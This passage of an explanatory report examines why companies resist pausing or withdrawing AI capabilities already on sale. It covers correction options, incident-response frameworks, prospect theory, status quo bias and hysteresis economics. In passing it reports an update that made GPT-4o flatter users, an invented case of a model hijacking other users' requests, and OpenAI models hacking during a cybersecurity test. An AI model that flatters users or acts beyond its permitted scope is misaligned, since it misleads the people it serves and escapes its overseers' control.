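# Why organisations resist pausing or withdrawing AI capabilities already in commercial use

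## What withdrawing an AI capability involves

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to artificial intelligence (AI) models, which write text and code, answer questions and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The most capable general-purpose models of their time are called frontier models. Developers test these models before release, but some dangers appear only afterwards. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) give two reasons in *Deployment corrections*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Tests before launch cannot cover every use and misuse, and a model already on sale can gain abilities when outsiders connect it to new tools or find better ways of prompting it.

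Once evidence appears that an AI capability causes harm, the firm selling it has to decide whether to continue. Understanding why a firm might resist stopping first requires knowing what its options are, who decides, and what would count as resistance.

### Terms

A deployed capability is something an AI system can do that customers can already use. It may be a whole model, a feature such as web browsing, or a permitted use such as medical advice. Withdrawal means removing a deployed capability from some or all customers, for a time or for good. For example, OpenAI took its AI text classifier, which guessed whether a machine had written a passage, offline because of its low accuracy. A pause is a temporary stop that the firm expects to end once certain conditions hold, whether or not it has stated them. In one invented case in *Deployment corrections*, a company takes its model off the market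 when a new kind of attack defeats the model's filters, and brings it back after strengthening and testing its defences.

A rollback replaces a deployed version with an earlier one. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI returned ChatGPT users to an older version of GPT-4o because an update had made the model flatter them. Retirement is the planned end of a model's or product's availability, usually with notice and a replacement. OpenAI retired its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in August 2026 and moved its most useful features into ChatGPT, according to Forristal's *The AI graveyard*.

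Firms often end AI products. Forristal cites an estimate by S&P Global Market Intelligence that corporate parents eventually abandon about 42% of AI initiatives, for reasons that include weak demand and lack of money. These endings need no special explanation. The harder cases are capabilities that sell and that customers already have. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes. The pause held back future products but withdrew nothing already in use.

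### Five kinds of correction

O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of "deployment correction", the most drastic of which is removing a model altogether. Limits on users are among the milder kinds. A developer can block particular people or groups by internet address or verified identity. OpenAI blocked a whole country when it cut off ChatGPT in Italy. A developer can also keep a list of approved customers who retain access when everyone else loses it. These limits work only as far as the developer knows who its users are, and people who reach a model through another company's app are harder to identify.

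Limits on frequency reduce how much anyone can use a model without changing the model itself. The developer caps the number of prompts per hour, the model's calls to other software, or the number of applications that run on it. A disinformation campaign produces less if each account can get only a few outputs an hour.

Limits on features reduce what the model itself can or will do. The developer may shorten the context window (the amount of text the model can take into account at once), stop customers from fine-tuning the model (training it further for their own purposes), or filter out dangerous outputs such as malware and viral genomes. It may also retrain the model to refuse certain requests. O'Brien and colleagues note that the usual retraining method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, steers a model away from using an ability without removing it. These limits can also disrupt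 customers' products. For example, an application that relies on prompts longer than the new context window stops working.

A developer can restrict what customers may do with a model while leaving it otherwise unchanged. It can forbid high-stakes applications such as self-driving cars, offer single-purpose versions, or cut off the model's access to outside tools. To ban a use, the developer must again know its customers.

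Even a full shutdown can vary in severity. The firm can withdraw the current version, and older versions too if it cannot tell whether they share the fault. It can also cut power to the machines, delete the model, or keep it offline until an independent reviewer approves its return.

Developers can combine all of these measures. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes them as a spectrum and adds that they need continuous monitoring and thresholds that the firm sets in advance. This range matters when judging firms, because a company that declines to shut a model down may already have filtered its outputs or dropped its riskiest customers, which may or may not be enough, depending on the harm.

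Milder options exist partly because a full shutdown is so disruptive. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its language model Galactica after three days, before many other products had come to depend on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to act once a model is built into a lot of other software. In 2023 this was a plausible forecast with little evidence for or against it.

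### Why control of the weights matters

Every correction on the list depends on the firm controlling access to the model. A model's weights are the numbers fixed by training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. If the firm keeps the weights on computers it controls and customers send requests over the internet, the firm can block any request. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and run them elsewhere, and taking down the download page does not remove those copies. The firm also loses control if the weights are stolen or leaked. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their scheme because they consider restrictions on them "largely unenforceable".

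A partner company that holds a copy of a model's weights could keep running the model after its developer has stopped, so developers are advised to require partners to comply with a decision to withdraw it. Cloud companies, whose data centres run most large AI deployments, could detect harmful use of an open model on their servers and shut it down, but they cannot control private machines.

In July 2025 a committee of the California State Assembly drafted amendments to the state's AI safety bill, SB 53, that would have made developers disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. A firm cannot reverse the release of a model's weights, so this disclosure hardly matters for published models. Resistance to withdrawal therefore mostly concerns models that firms host.

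### From signal to return

O'Brien and colleagues borrow a four-stage process from computer security: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. During preparation, before anything has gone wrong, the developer works out how its model might cause great harm, chooses the thresholds that trigger a response, arranges fallbacks with customers and writes down who may decide what. One sample threshold is clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a novel dangerous pathogen. The developer would then hold an emergency meeting, limit the model to safety-critical customers and return everyone else to the previous generation until it had solved the problem.

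The remaining stages run from the first signal to the product's return. Signals come from inside and outside the firm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, lists automated monitoring, employee warnings, user feedback, and notification by regulators or the press.

Analysts then separate true incidents from false alarms and from harmless events such as authorised tests, rank the incidents by expected impact, and pass the most serious up to the head of security and above. The alarm threshold has to be low enough to catch dangerous models, but not so low that staff stop treating alarms as emergencies or the firm needlessly hurts its customers by withdrawing a sound product.

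A serious case involves people from across the company. O'Brien and colleagues would include security staff, the model's developers, lawyers, communications staff, the relevant business units and outside experts. Safety staff can estimate what the model might do, product staff know which customers' applications would break, and lawyers know whether the contracts allow an interruption. Sales staff can say which customers are likely to leave for a competitor. Executives have to weigh these concerns against one another, often before they have all the facts.

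Who makes the choice varies, and firms have published little about it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards for deploying frontier capabilities, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Firms could also make some responses automatic, as in nuclear reactors that shut themselves down on an abnormal reading. They could let many employees trigger others, as Toyota does with the cord that lets any worker stop the production line. O'Brien and colleagues do not recommend a particular division of authority. In another of their invented cases, though, a model starts hijacking other users' requests in the middle of the night, and the leader of the security team, relying on a written plan, shuts it down while the chief executive sleeps.

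Carrying out a decision to withdraw a capability also takes time. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the GPT-4o rollback took around 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. Customers need notice, and those who run safety-critical services need it first, along with a fallback.

The last part of a withdrawal is setting conditions for the model's return. O'Brien and colleagues recommend extensive testing, ideally with outside auditors, and an extremely high bar for any model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure. If no repair works, they say the developer should decommission the model. They also warn that minimum-uptime guarantees in ordinary service contracts put pressure on the developer to restore a dangerous model early, so they suggest an exception for emergencies.

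### What firms have disclosed

Outsiders know little about how companies would carry out these steps. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, entered "No information found" under serious-incident reporting frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In response to the institute's survey, OpenAI said it could quickly roll back models worldwide and restrict their functions, and that it had escalation thresholds and staff on call, but the published answer does not give the thresholds. The Chinese developer Z.ai's account, also self-reported, was more specific. It claimed a tested ability to roll back within 12 hours, at least one live emergency drill in the past year, and a response plan with a named incident commander.

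Developers have disclosed more under legal pressure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that these frameworks must outline the developers' incident response. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its framework covers how it responds to safety incidents. In its own framework, OpenAI describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan with procedures for rating severity and notifying the right teams. The incident section of OpenAI's framework includes no threshold for shutting down a model, deadline for deciding or named decision-maker.

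Regulators learn more than the public does. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, sets out the deadlines for reporting incidents to them. California requires a report within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's code of practice allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm, and asks firms to report the corrective measures they have taken or recommend. A company can meet these deadlines before it has decided what to do with the product.

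### A test for resistance

A firm resists pausing or withdrawing an AI capability when its delay or refusal goes beyond what its own stated standard, or a fair weighing of costs and harms, would justify.

The firm's own standard, where one exists, is the easier part to check. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies on severe risks. Kodama and Chen explain that such promises now have legal force in California, where a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to one million dollars per violation. But people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold in the firm's policy. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), several experts argued that a hack by OpenAI's models during a cybersecurity test appeared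 to put them at the level the company defines as "critical", where it had pledged to pause development. That dispute was about development, but the same kind of dispute can arise over a product already in use.

A fair decision about withdrawing a capability has to weigh the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a rare fault could affect a great many people, as could the loss of a service they relied on. O'Brien and colleagues accept that in some industries a sudden shutdown could itself cost lives. The decision also depends on how strong the evidence is, what a few more days of checking would add, and whether a smaller correction would deal with most of the danger. The firm's lost revenue should count too, with the same weight as anyone else's loss.

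Suppose a firm learns that its model sometimes gives dangerous advice about drug doses. If the firm blocks questions about doses and spends two days reproducing the fault, its delay is prudent. If it leaves the feature untouched for six weeks and keeps asking for more studies, without saying what result would decide whether to remove the feature, it is resisting withdrawal, unless it can show that removal would have hurt more patients than it protected.

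The two halves of the test can give different answers. A firm may keep to its own lax standard and still leave in place a harm that no fair weighing would accept, while another may break a strict promise that was unwise to make. It is better to report which half a firm has failed than to give a single verdict. The result often depends largely on when the firm had the evidence, when it acted, and what it did in the meantime. Outsiders often cannot establish when the firm had the evidence, and the report should then say that nobody outside the firm can tell whether it failed.

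Resistance, where it occurs, has three competing explanations. The psychological explanation is that decision-makers weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain and prefer existing arrangements, so giving up a product in use seems worse to them than it is. The business explanation is that managers calculate soundly, and that revenue, customers' dependence and the cost of re-entering a market can make it profitable to keep a capability running, even when outsiders bear some of the harm. The organisational explanation is that routines, divided authority and past commitments can keep a product on sale even if most of the people involved would have withdrawn it had the decision been theirs alone.

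## The first view: loss aversion and the status quo hold firms back

Suppose an AI feature earns a company money every month, and staff then find that it may do serious damage. If they had found this before launch, the company might well have shelved the feature. On the psychological explanation, the company hesitates now because its executives judge outcomes from a different starting point. Before launch, the company had no revenue from the feature, so shelving it meant going without a gain. After launch, the revenue is part of the year's forecast, the company has hired people because of it, and investors know the user numbers. Executives feel withdrawal as a loss because it would leave the company worse off than it is now.

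Executives who weigh gains, losses and risks as most people do in experiments may resist pausing or withdrawing an AI capability even if they are neither careless nor greedy. Almost all of those experiments study individuals choosing alone, many of them students, so they can show that people have these habits but not how much the habits affect companies.

### How prospect theory scores a choice

According to expected utility theory, long the standard account of choice under risk, people assign each possible outcome a value, multiply that value by the outcome's probability and add up the results. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) criticised this as a description of how people actually choose and offered a replacement. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) extended the replacement to choices with any number of outcomes and estimated its parameters from an experiment.

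In prospect theory, a person first frames a choice, which includes settling on a reference point, the level that counts as neither a gain nor a loss. The person then values the options according to two curves.

The value curve turns amounts of money into felt value. It flattens as the amounts grow, so going from a loss of 100 to a loss of 200 hurts more than going from 1,100 to 1,200. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, which is what loss aversion means. With the 1992 estimates, the formulas are:

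- value of a gain of x = x^0.88
- value of a loss of x = −2.25 × x^0.88

A gain of 100 is therefore worth about 57.5, while a loss of 100 is worth about −129.5.

The weighting curve turns probabilities into decision weights. People give unlikely outcomes more weight than their probability warrants, and likely or middling ones less. The formula is:

- weight of probability p = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

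The exponent c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 50% chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.42, while a 50% chance of a loss gets 0.45 and a 10% chance of a loss gets 0.17. An option's score is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its weight. The full theory has a more elaborate rule for options with several gains or several losses, but both rules give the same score when there is at most one of each, as in the examples below.

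Tversky and Kahneman got these numbers from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, in three one-hour sessions each. On a computer, the students chose between a gamble and a series of sure amounts until their choices had narrowed down what the gamble was worth to them. The median student treated a 50% chance of losing $200 as no worse than a sure loss of $89, although the gamble loses $100 on average. A 1% chance of losing $400, which costs $4 on average, seemed as bad as a sure loss of $14. The students would gamble to avoid a likely loss but pay to avoid an unlikely one. The pattern reversed for gains, and 22 of the 25 students showed the full pattern across both gains and losses.

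The sample was small and the answers were noisy. When students faced the same gamble in two sessions, the correlation between their answers averaged only 0.55. They received $25 whatever they chose, although Tversky and Kahneman cite other research in which real payoffs made little difference. The two researchers trust the shape of the curves more than the exact parameters, and the worked example below deserves the same caution.

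### One feature, judged before and after launch

Suppose a feature earns a firm 100 units of money but carries a 50% chance of losing it 220 through lawsuits, fines and departing customers. The average loss is 110, so the firm would be 10 worse off on average than without the feature. A firm that went by expected value would not launch it, and would withdraw it if it were already on sale.

Executives deciding whether to launch the feature use having no feature as their reference point. If all goes well they gain 100, and if it goes badly they lose 120 (the 220 minus the 100 earned). The gain of 100 has a value of 57.5, which contributes 0.42 × 57.5, or about 24. The loss of 120 has a value of −152, which contributes 0.45 × −152, or about −69. The total is about −45, lower than the 0 for not launching, so they do not launch.

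Executives who judge the feature from current earnings already count the 100 as theirs, so withdrawing the feature is a certain loss of 100, which scores about −130. Keeping it leads to either no change or a loss of 220. That loss has a value of −259 and a weight of 0.45, so keeping the feature scores about −118. This is the better score, so they keep a feature they would have refused to launch.

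The result changes if the possible loss is less likely but larger. If keeping the feature carries a 10% chance of losing 1,200, the average loss is 120. Measured from current earnings, keeping it scores about −196 and withdrawing it still scores −130, so the executives withdraw it.

| Possible loss | Reference point | Score for having the feature | Score for not having it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
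| 50% chance of 220 | Before launch | −45 | 0 | Do not launch |
| 50% chance of 220 | Current earnings | −118 | −130 | Keep |
| 10% chance of 1,200 | Before launch | −141 | 0 | Do not launch |
| 10% chance of 1,200 | Current earnings | −196 | −130 | Withdraw |

Loss aversion cannot explain why the executives keep the feature in this example. Once they judge from current earnings, both options are losses, and the theory multiplies both by 2.25. Without that multiplier, keeping the feature still scores better, at −52 against −58, so any other loss-aversion figure would give the same choice.

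Three other things produce the result. The reference point has moved, so withdrawal now counts as a loss. The value curve flattens, so a loss of 220 feels less than 2.2 times as bad as a loss of 100. The executives also give a 50% chance a weight of only 0.45. The flattening and the weighting are both needed, because with either one alone, keeping and withdrawing come out almost exactly level.

Loss aversion has more effect on the decision to launch. If the possible loss is 180 instead of 220, the feature makes 10 on average. Before launch, it scores about +3 without loss aversion, so the firm launches it, but about −24 with loss aversion, so the firm does not. If executives were loss averse in this way, they would launch too few risky products. They would also keep some that they should withdraw, but for a different reason.

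The example also suggests how much resistance to expect. At even odds, expected value favours withdrawal once the possible loss exceeds 200, but executives who follow prospect theory hold out until it reaches about 245. At a 10% chance of loss, they withdraw too early, once the possible loss exceeds about 750, although expected value favours keeping the feature up to 1,000. With these estimates, the psychological explanation accounts for resistance to withdrawal only when the decision is close and the loss is fairly likely. It does not explain why a firm would keep a product that is very likely to ruin it, and it predicts that firms will be too cautious about rare disasters. The calculation also counts only losses that fall on the firm, so it leaves out harm to outsiders that causes the firm no loss.

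This explanation assumes that executives take current earnings as their reference point, which the theory does not guarantee. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that no formal theory of framing exists. An executive who has already written off the feature's revenue, perhaps because a replacement is about to launch, would score withdrawal at 0 and keeping the feature at −45, the same scores as before launch. Testing the explanation on a real company would require evidence of the comparison its executives made, such as a memo that compares the cost of withdrawal with this year's forecast.

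### Rare dangers that people read about or live with

The executives in the example withdrew the feature with the rare danger because they gave a 10% chance a weight of 0.17. This overweighting is typical of people who read the odds in a description. Tversky and Kahneman warn that their probability weighting curve is unreliable near its ends, where people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it. Their formula fits well only between 5% and 95%, and some of the dangers that worry AI developers most are probably less likely than 5%.

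People who learn the odds from experience tend to err in the opposite direction. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave some participants a written description of two gambles. Others had to learn the odds by pressing buttons that produced one outcome per press. They could press as often as they liked before making a single choice that counted. One problem offered a sure loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32. Most of those who read the odds took the sure loss, while most of those who pressed the buttons took the gamble. This was partly because people sampled only a few outcomes, and a rare loss often doesn't appear in a short run of draws.

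A small change in weight would reverse the decision about the feature. If the executives stopped overweighting the 10% chance and gave it a weight of 0.10, its true probability, keeping the feature would score about −115 and they would keep it.

An executive who reads about a 10% risk in a safety report may therefore want to withdraw a feature, while a colleague who has watched it run for a year without trouble wants to keep it. That year is evidence of safety, but weak evidence. If the chance of a disaster were 10% a year, the feature would still have a 90% chance of getting through any given year without one.

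### Do people favour whatever already exists?

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) tested whether people prefer an option simply because it is the current one. They gave questionnaires to 486 students, more than three-quarters of them in the first year of a business degree, and paid them nothing. Each question described a decision with two to four options. In the neutral version all the options were new, and in the others one was already in place. For example, some students were asked to imagine inheriting money and having to invest it, while others imagined inheriting a portfolio already invested in one of the same securities, which they could change at insignificant cost.

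Students chose most options most often when they were the status quo, less often in the neutral version, and least often when another option was the status quo. One question asked students to divide a safety budget between cars and highways. When they had four splits to choose from, 18% picked 70% for cars and 30% for highways in the neutral version. The figure was 52% when the commission in the question already used that split, and 16% when it used one of the others.

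Across all the questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the effect in an equation, in which the share of people choosing an option as the status quo equals 0.17 plus 0.83 times the share choosing it in the neutral version. Unpopular options therefore gained the most from being the status quo. Suppose that 45% of a board would keep an AI product if no option were the status quo. By this equation, the share would rise to about 54% once the product was on sale. Applying a student questionnaire to a boardroom gives only a rough idea of the effect's size, but it suggests that the bias is large enough to settle a divided vote without being able to overturn a strong consensus.

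In another question, students played the head of a consulting firm who could move between an older office building and a newer, better-placed one, with the new landlord paying for the move. Those in the newer building wanted an average rent cut of about 22% to move to the older one. Those in the older building would pay only about 10% more, measured on the same base, to move to the newer one. Students thus wanted about twice as much to give up the better building as they would pay to get it.

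The question closest to withdrawing a product was about a choice the students had made themselves. As managers of a regional airline, they leased a fleet for one year and then chose again for the next, with no charge for changing. In the cleanest version, 62% of the students who started with a forecast of bad business leased a large fleet. Among those who got the same forecast in the second year, after a good first year, 79% leased one. Students were more likely to lease a large fleet in bad times if they had already chosen one in good times. Other versions gave weaker results, and in one the differences were slightly in the opposite direction.

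### Replications and real decisions

The original study was weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, calculated that for the options they repeated, the original samples had on average only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size reported. They published their plans in advance and ran their replication online in two rounds. In the first, 311 American participants answered two of the original questions, about a safety budget and the colour of a newly ordered car. A year later, another 316 answered those two and two more, about investments and a choice between college jobs. The bias appeared again in every question except the one about the car, where they found little or no bias. It was strongest for the budget, where presenting an option as the status quo rather than as an alternative multiplied the odds of someone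 choosing it by about 2.5 or more.

In the exception, the buyer only has to tell the dealer to change the colour of a car that has not yet arrived, and knows exactly what will happen. Changing jobs, by contrast, means moving house and working with strangers. Xiao and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed such drawbacks and uncertainties in the other scenarios even where the text did not mention them. If so, part of what looks like bias is a sensible response to the likely drawbacks of change. Withdrawing an AI capability has real drawbacks and uncertain effects, so some preference for keeping it would be reasonable. The experiments cannot show how much of that preference would remain once someone had listed the drawbacks and weighed them properly.

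Decisions with real consequences raise the same difficulty. Samuelson and Zeckhauser examined the health insurance of some 9,000 Harvard employees, who could change plans every year, though only about 3% did. Among employees aged 42 to 51, the long-established Blue Cross plan covered 43% of those who had enrolled before 1980 but only 23% of recent enrolees. Since both groups had the same choice of plans, the gap suggests that many earlier enrolees kept their plan because they already had it. But they may also have wanted to keep their doctor, which is a good reason to stay.

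When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version of its own plan, 466 of its members switched to it within a year, far more than usually changed plans. They could keep their doctors, and the new plan was familiar. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, a laboratory study, also suggests that people may stick to the status quo more when the alternatives are unlike it. Filtering an AI feature's outputs or rolling it back to last month's version changes much less than removing it. A firm with a status quo bias would therefore be expected to try these milder corrections first. A careful firm might do the same because they disrupt customers less, so the choice alone doesn't show whether a firm is biased.

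### What owners demand for what they have

*The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) linked the preference for the status quo to loss aversion. If people dislike losing something more than they like gaining it, they will keep what they have unless the alternative is clearly better. Loss aversion also predicts the endowment effect, in which people value a thing more once they own it.

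The best-known evidence for the endowment effect involves coffee mugs. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) first had 44 Cornell students trade tokens. The experimenters told each student how much cash a token would bring them, an amount that varied between students. Trade went almost exactly as economic theory predicts. The experimenters then gave every second student a mug that sold for $6 in the campus shop and ran four markets under the same rules.

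The mugs were assigned at random, so owners and non-owners should have valued them equally on average, and about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands in each market. Only between one and four did. The median owner wanted $5.25 for a mug, and the median buyer offered $2.25 or $2.75. Because the tokens had traded freely, neither confusion about the rules nor bargaining habits could easily explain the gap. Three further experiments gave similar results with mugs, pens and folding binoculars.

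It is less clear whether practice removes the gap between owners' and buyers' prices. Kahneman and colleagues saw no general sign of learning over repeated markets, but in one of their experiments, owners' median price fell from 3.8 times the buyers' price in the first mug market to 1.8 times in the fifth.

Other economists doubt that ownership causes the gap. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap*, suspected that participants misunderstood how to state what a thing was worth to them. When they repeated the mug experiment after training people in the pricing method, giving them paid practice and keeping their answers anonymous, the gap between owners and buyers disappeared. *Experimenting with the Coase theorem*, a later critique of the 1990 experiments, offers four explanations of their results, one of which is the endowment effect. So the gap is real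 under ordinary instructions, but it does not prove that ownership changes how people feel about a thing.

The mugs have another weakness as a model of an AI product. Kahneman and colleagues expected no endowment effect for things that people hold only to sell, and they found none when people traded tokens. A feature that exists to earn money may be more like a token than a mug, and executives who see it that way should give it up as soon as the figures favour doing so. A defender of the psychological explanation can reply that executives do not trade the feature for a known sum. They live with its revenue from month to month, as the students would have lived with their mugs, and some of them built it. However, attachment to one's own past decisions belongs with the organisational explanation.

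### How large loss aversion is

Critics have questioned loss aversion itself. Walasek and Stewart (2015), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, offered people a series of gambles with even odds of winning one amount or losing another. When the possible gains ranged twice as high as the possible losses, as in many earlier experiments, people seemed loss averse. When the two ranges were equal, the effect disappeared, and when the losses ranged higher, it reversed. They concluded that people judge an amount partly by comparing it with others they have just seen. On this account, executives who regularly deal with large losses might take another calmly.

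Gal and Rucker (2018) argued in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* that the evidence does not show that losses generally have more impact than gains, and that inertia and other causes can explain the endowment effect and the preference for the status quo. Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020) replied in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, using several samples totalling more than 17,000 people. They found loss aversion in each sample, but less of it among people who were better educated or knew more about the thing at stake. If this holds for executives, those who know a product's market well should be less prone to loss aversion than the average participant in an experiment.

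Prospect theory as a whole has held up in a large test. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put the 1979 questions to more than 4,000 people in 19 countries and replicated nearly all the original patterns, although some were weaker. This result matters more for withdrawal than the dispute about loss aversion does, because the patterns include people's readiness to gamble when the alternative is a certain loss.

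*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 published estimates and found an average of 1.955, a little below the 1992 estimate of 2.25. With the lower figure, the firm in the worked example makes the same choices. The feature with the 50% risk scores about −36 before launch, so the firm still declines to launch it. Measured from current earnings, keeping the feature scores −102 and withdrawing it scores −112, so the firm still keeps it.

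### Preferring to do nothing

In most of these experiments, keeping the status quo also meant doing nothing, so a preference for existing arrangements is easy to confuse with a preference for inaction. In *Status-quo and omission biases* (1992), Ritov and Baron separated the two with scenarios in which things would change unless someone acted. People still preferred not to act. They also reacted more strongly to a bad outcome when an action had caused it, whether or not the action had preserved the status quo. People showed no preference for the status quo in a task that required no action. Ritov and Baron concluded that a bias towards inaction accounts for at least part of what others had called status quo bias.

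The bias can affect decisions about life and death. In the earlier study *Reluctance to vaccinate* (1990), Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine a disease that kills some children and a vaccine that prevents it but can itself kill. Many would accept the vaccine only if it killed far fewer children than the disease, and some would accept no vaccine deaths at all. They would rather let more children die from the disease than cause fewer deaths by vaccinating.

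Baron and Ritov, in *Reference points and omission bias*, varied the status quo independently of whether people acted. Participants always judged an act that led to the worse outcome more harshly than an omission that led to it. When the outcome was the better one, the difference shrank or reversed. Fear of being to blame for a bad result thus seems to explain much of the reluctance to act.

Executives deciding whether to withdraw an AI product face both kinds of harm. If they leave a medical chatbot running and it gives someone dangerous advice, they have harmed that person by not acting. If they switch it off and someone who relied on it goes without help, they have harmed that person by acting. A fair weighing would count the two harms equally, but omission bias makes the second seem worse. Running a chatbot is also something the company does, but it can seem like inaction to executives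 because the chatbot stays on unless someone orders it turned off.

A company could test which of the two biases explains the resistance by having permission to offer a feature expire every six months unless an executive signed a renewal. If executives resist withdrawal because they count the revenue as already theirs, the expiry date should change little, because they would lose the same money by letting the permission lapse. If they resist because withdrawal requires them to act, more features should end, because a feature would now end without anyone doing anything.

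## The second view: keeping the capability is a business calculation

In the worked example on loss aversion, executives kept a feature that they would have refused to launch. An executive with no bias can make the same two choices, because it costs money to launch a product and to bring it back after withdrawing it. A firm that already sells the product therefore faces a different decision from a firm that does not.

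On this view, withdrawing a capability costs the firm more than it saves. Revenue stops at once while many of the bills continue, and some customers leave for good. The danger may also prove smaller than it first looked, or engineers may fix it within weeks. The firm will then have lost money by leaving the market and will have to spend more to re-enter it.

### Why firms leave at a lower price than they enter

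Economists call it hysteresis when a firm stays in a market under conditions that would not justify entering it. In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) observed that firms absorb operating losses for long periods without closing. His explanation builds on his earlier model in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989), in which a firm's selling price follows a random walk, moving up or down unpredictably from its current level.

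If the price were certain to stay where it is, the firm would enter when the price covered its running cost plus the interest on the launch cost. It would leave when the price was below its running cost minus the interest it saves by delaying any closing costs.

Uncertainty moves both points. Suppose the price has just fallen below the running cost. Leaving now would avoid only a very small loss, but the price may recover next month, and the firm would then have to pay for a second launch. It does better to wait until the losses are large enough to outweigh that chance. A firm outside the market waits too, because a price that barely justifies the launch may soon fall. Dixit describes the two firms as call options on each other (a call option is the right, but not the duty, to buy something at a fixed price). The firm outside can pay to enter and the firm inside can pay to leave, and each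 gives up a valuable right when it does.

Suppose a capability costs 400 to launch, 100 a year to run and nothing to close, and the interest rate is 2.5%. If revenue were constant, a firm would launch the capability at revenue of 110 a year and close it below 100. If revenue has no trend but typically moves by about 10% a year, then under Dixit's equations the launch point rises to about 147 and the closing point falls to about 77. If it moves by 20% a year, the points are about 178 and 66. Bigger swings widen the gap because revenue may recover further, while the losses from waiting stay limited as long as the firm can still close the capability later.

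This logic may apply to AI firms even if they can return to the market at little cost. A firm that switches off a model it hosts still has the weights and can switch the model back on cheaply. The main expense is winning back customers and repeating safety tests, which may be small after a short pause. Dixit found significant hysteresis even when the costs that a firm cannot recover are small.

A sound business calculation can also favour giving up a project early. Weeds (1999), in *‘Reverse Hysteresis’*, modelled research projects with unpredictable outcomes and found that a firm may abandon one sooner than the conventional rule advises, sometimes while it still expects a profit. Her result concerns unfinished research, so an AI firm might sensibly drop a model in development quickly but keep one already on sale.

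### A sound choice for the firm that is wrong overall

Suppose a firm sells an AI feature that has begun to cause trouble. This year the cost of refunds and extra checks will exceed the feature's revenue by 10. Engineers have an even chance of fixing the feature by next year. It will be worth 60 if they succeed and nothing if they fail. If the firm withdraws the feature now, bringing it back will cost 40.

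Keeping the feature costs the firm 10 this year. The fix has an even chance of working, and the feature is worth 60 if it does, so keeping it is worth 20 on average. If the firm withdraws the feature and the fix works, the firm pays 40 to relaunch and gains 20. If the fix fails, the firm doesn't relaunch and loses nothing. Withdrawing with the option to return is therefore worth 10 on average, so the firm does better to keep the feature. A firm that had never sold the feature would not launch it this year, because it would pay 40 to launch something worth 20 on average.

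The managers in this example know the odds, ignore what they have already spent, and would withdraw the feature if this year's loss came to more than 20, so they have not misjudged anything.

Suppose that keeping the feature for the year also harms people outside the firm by 15. Counting everyone, keeping it is worth 5 and withdrawing it is worth 10, so withdrawal is better overall even though keeping the feature is better for the firm. If the firm expected a court to make it pay for the whole harm, keeping the feature would be worth only 5 to the firm too, and the firm would withdraw it. It would still keep the feature if it expected to pay less than two-thirds of the harm, perhaps because victims could not trace their injuries to the product.

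Customers often get more from a product than they pay for it, and the firm's accounts leave out this gain as well as the harm. If this year's users gain 8 beyond the price, keeping the feature is worth 13 overall, and the firm is right to keep it despite the harm. A milder correction may be better than either withdrawing the feature or keeping it unchanged. If a filter costs the firm 3 and prevents 12 of the 15 units of harm, keeping the feature with the filter is worth 14 overall, more than withdrawal, even without counting users' extra gain. But the filter leaves the firm 3 worse off, so calculation alone would not lead it to install one.

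Some firms have promised to count such harms. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. The law therefore requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and with its stated public purpose. That duty allows its directors to withdraw the feature in the example, but does not specify how much weight they should give the 15.

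### Customers, contracts and the courts

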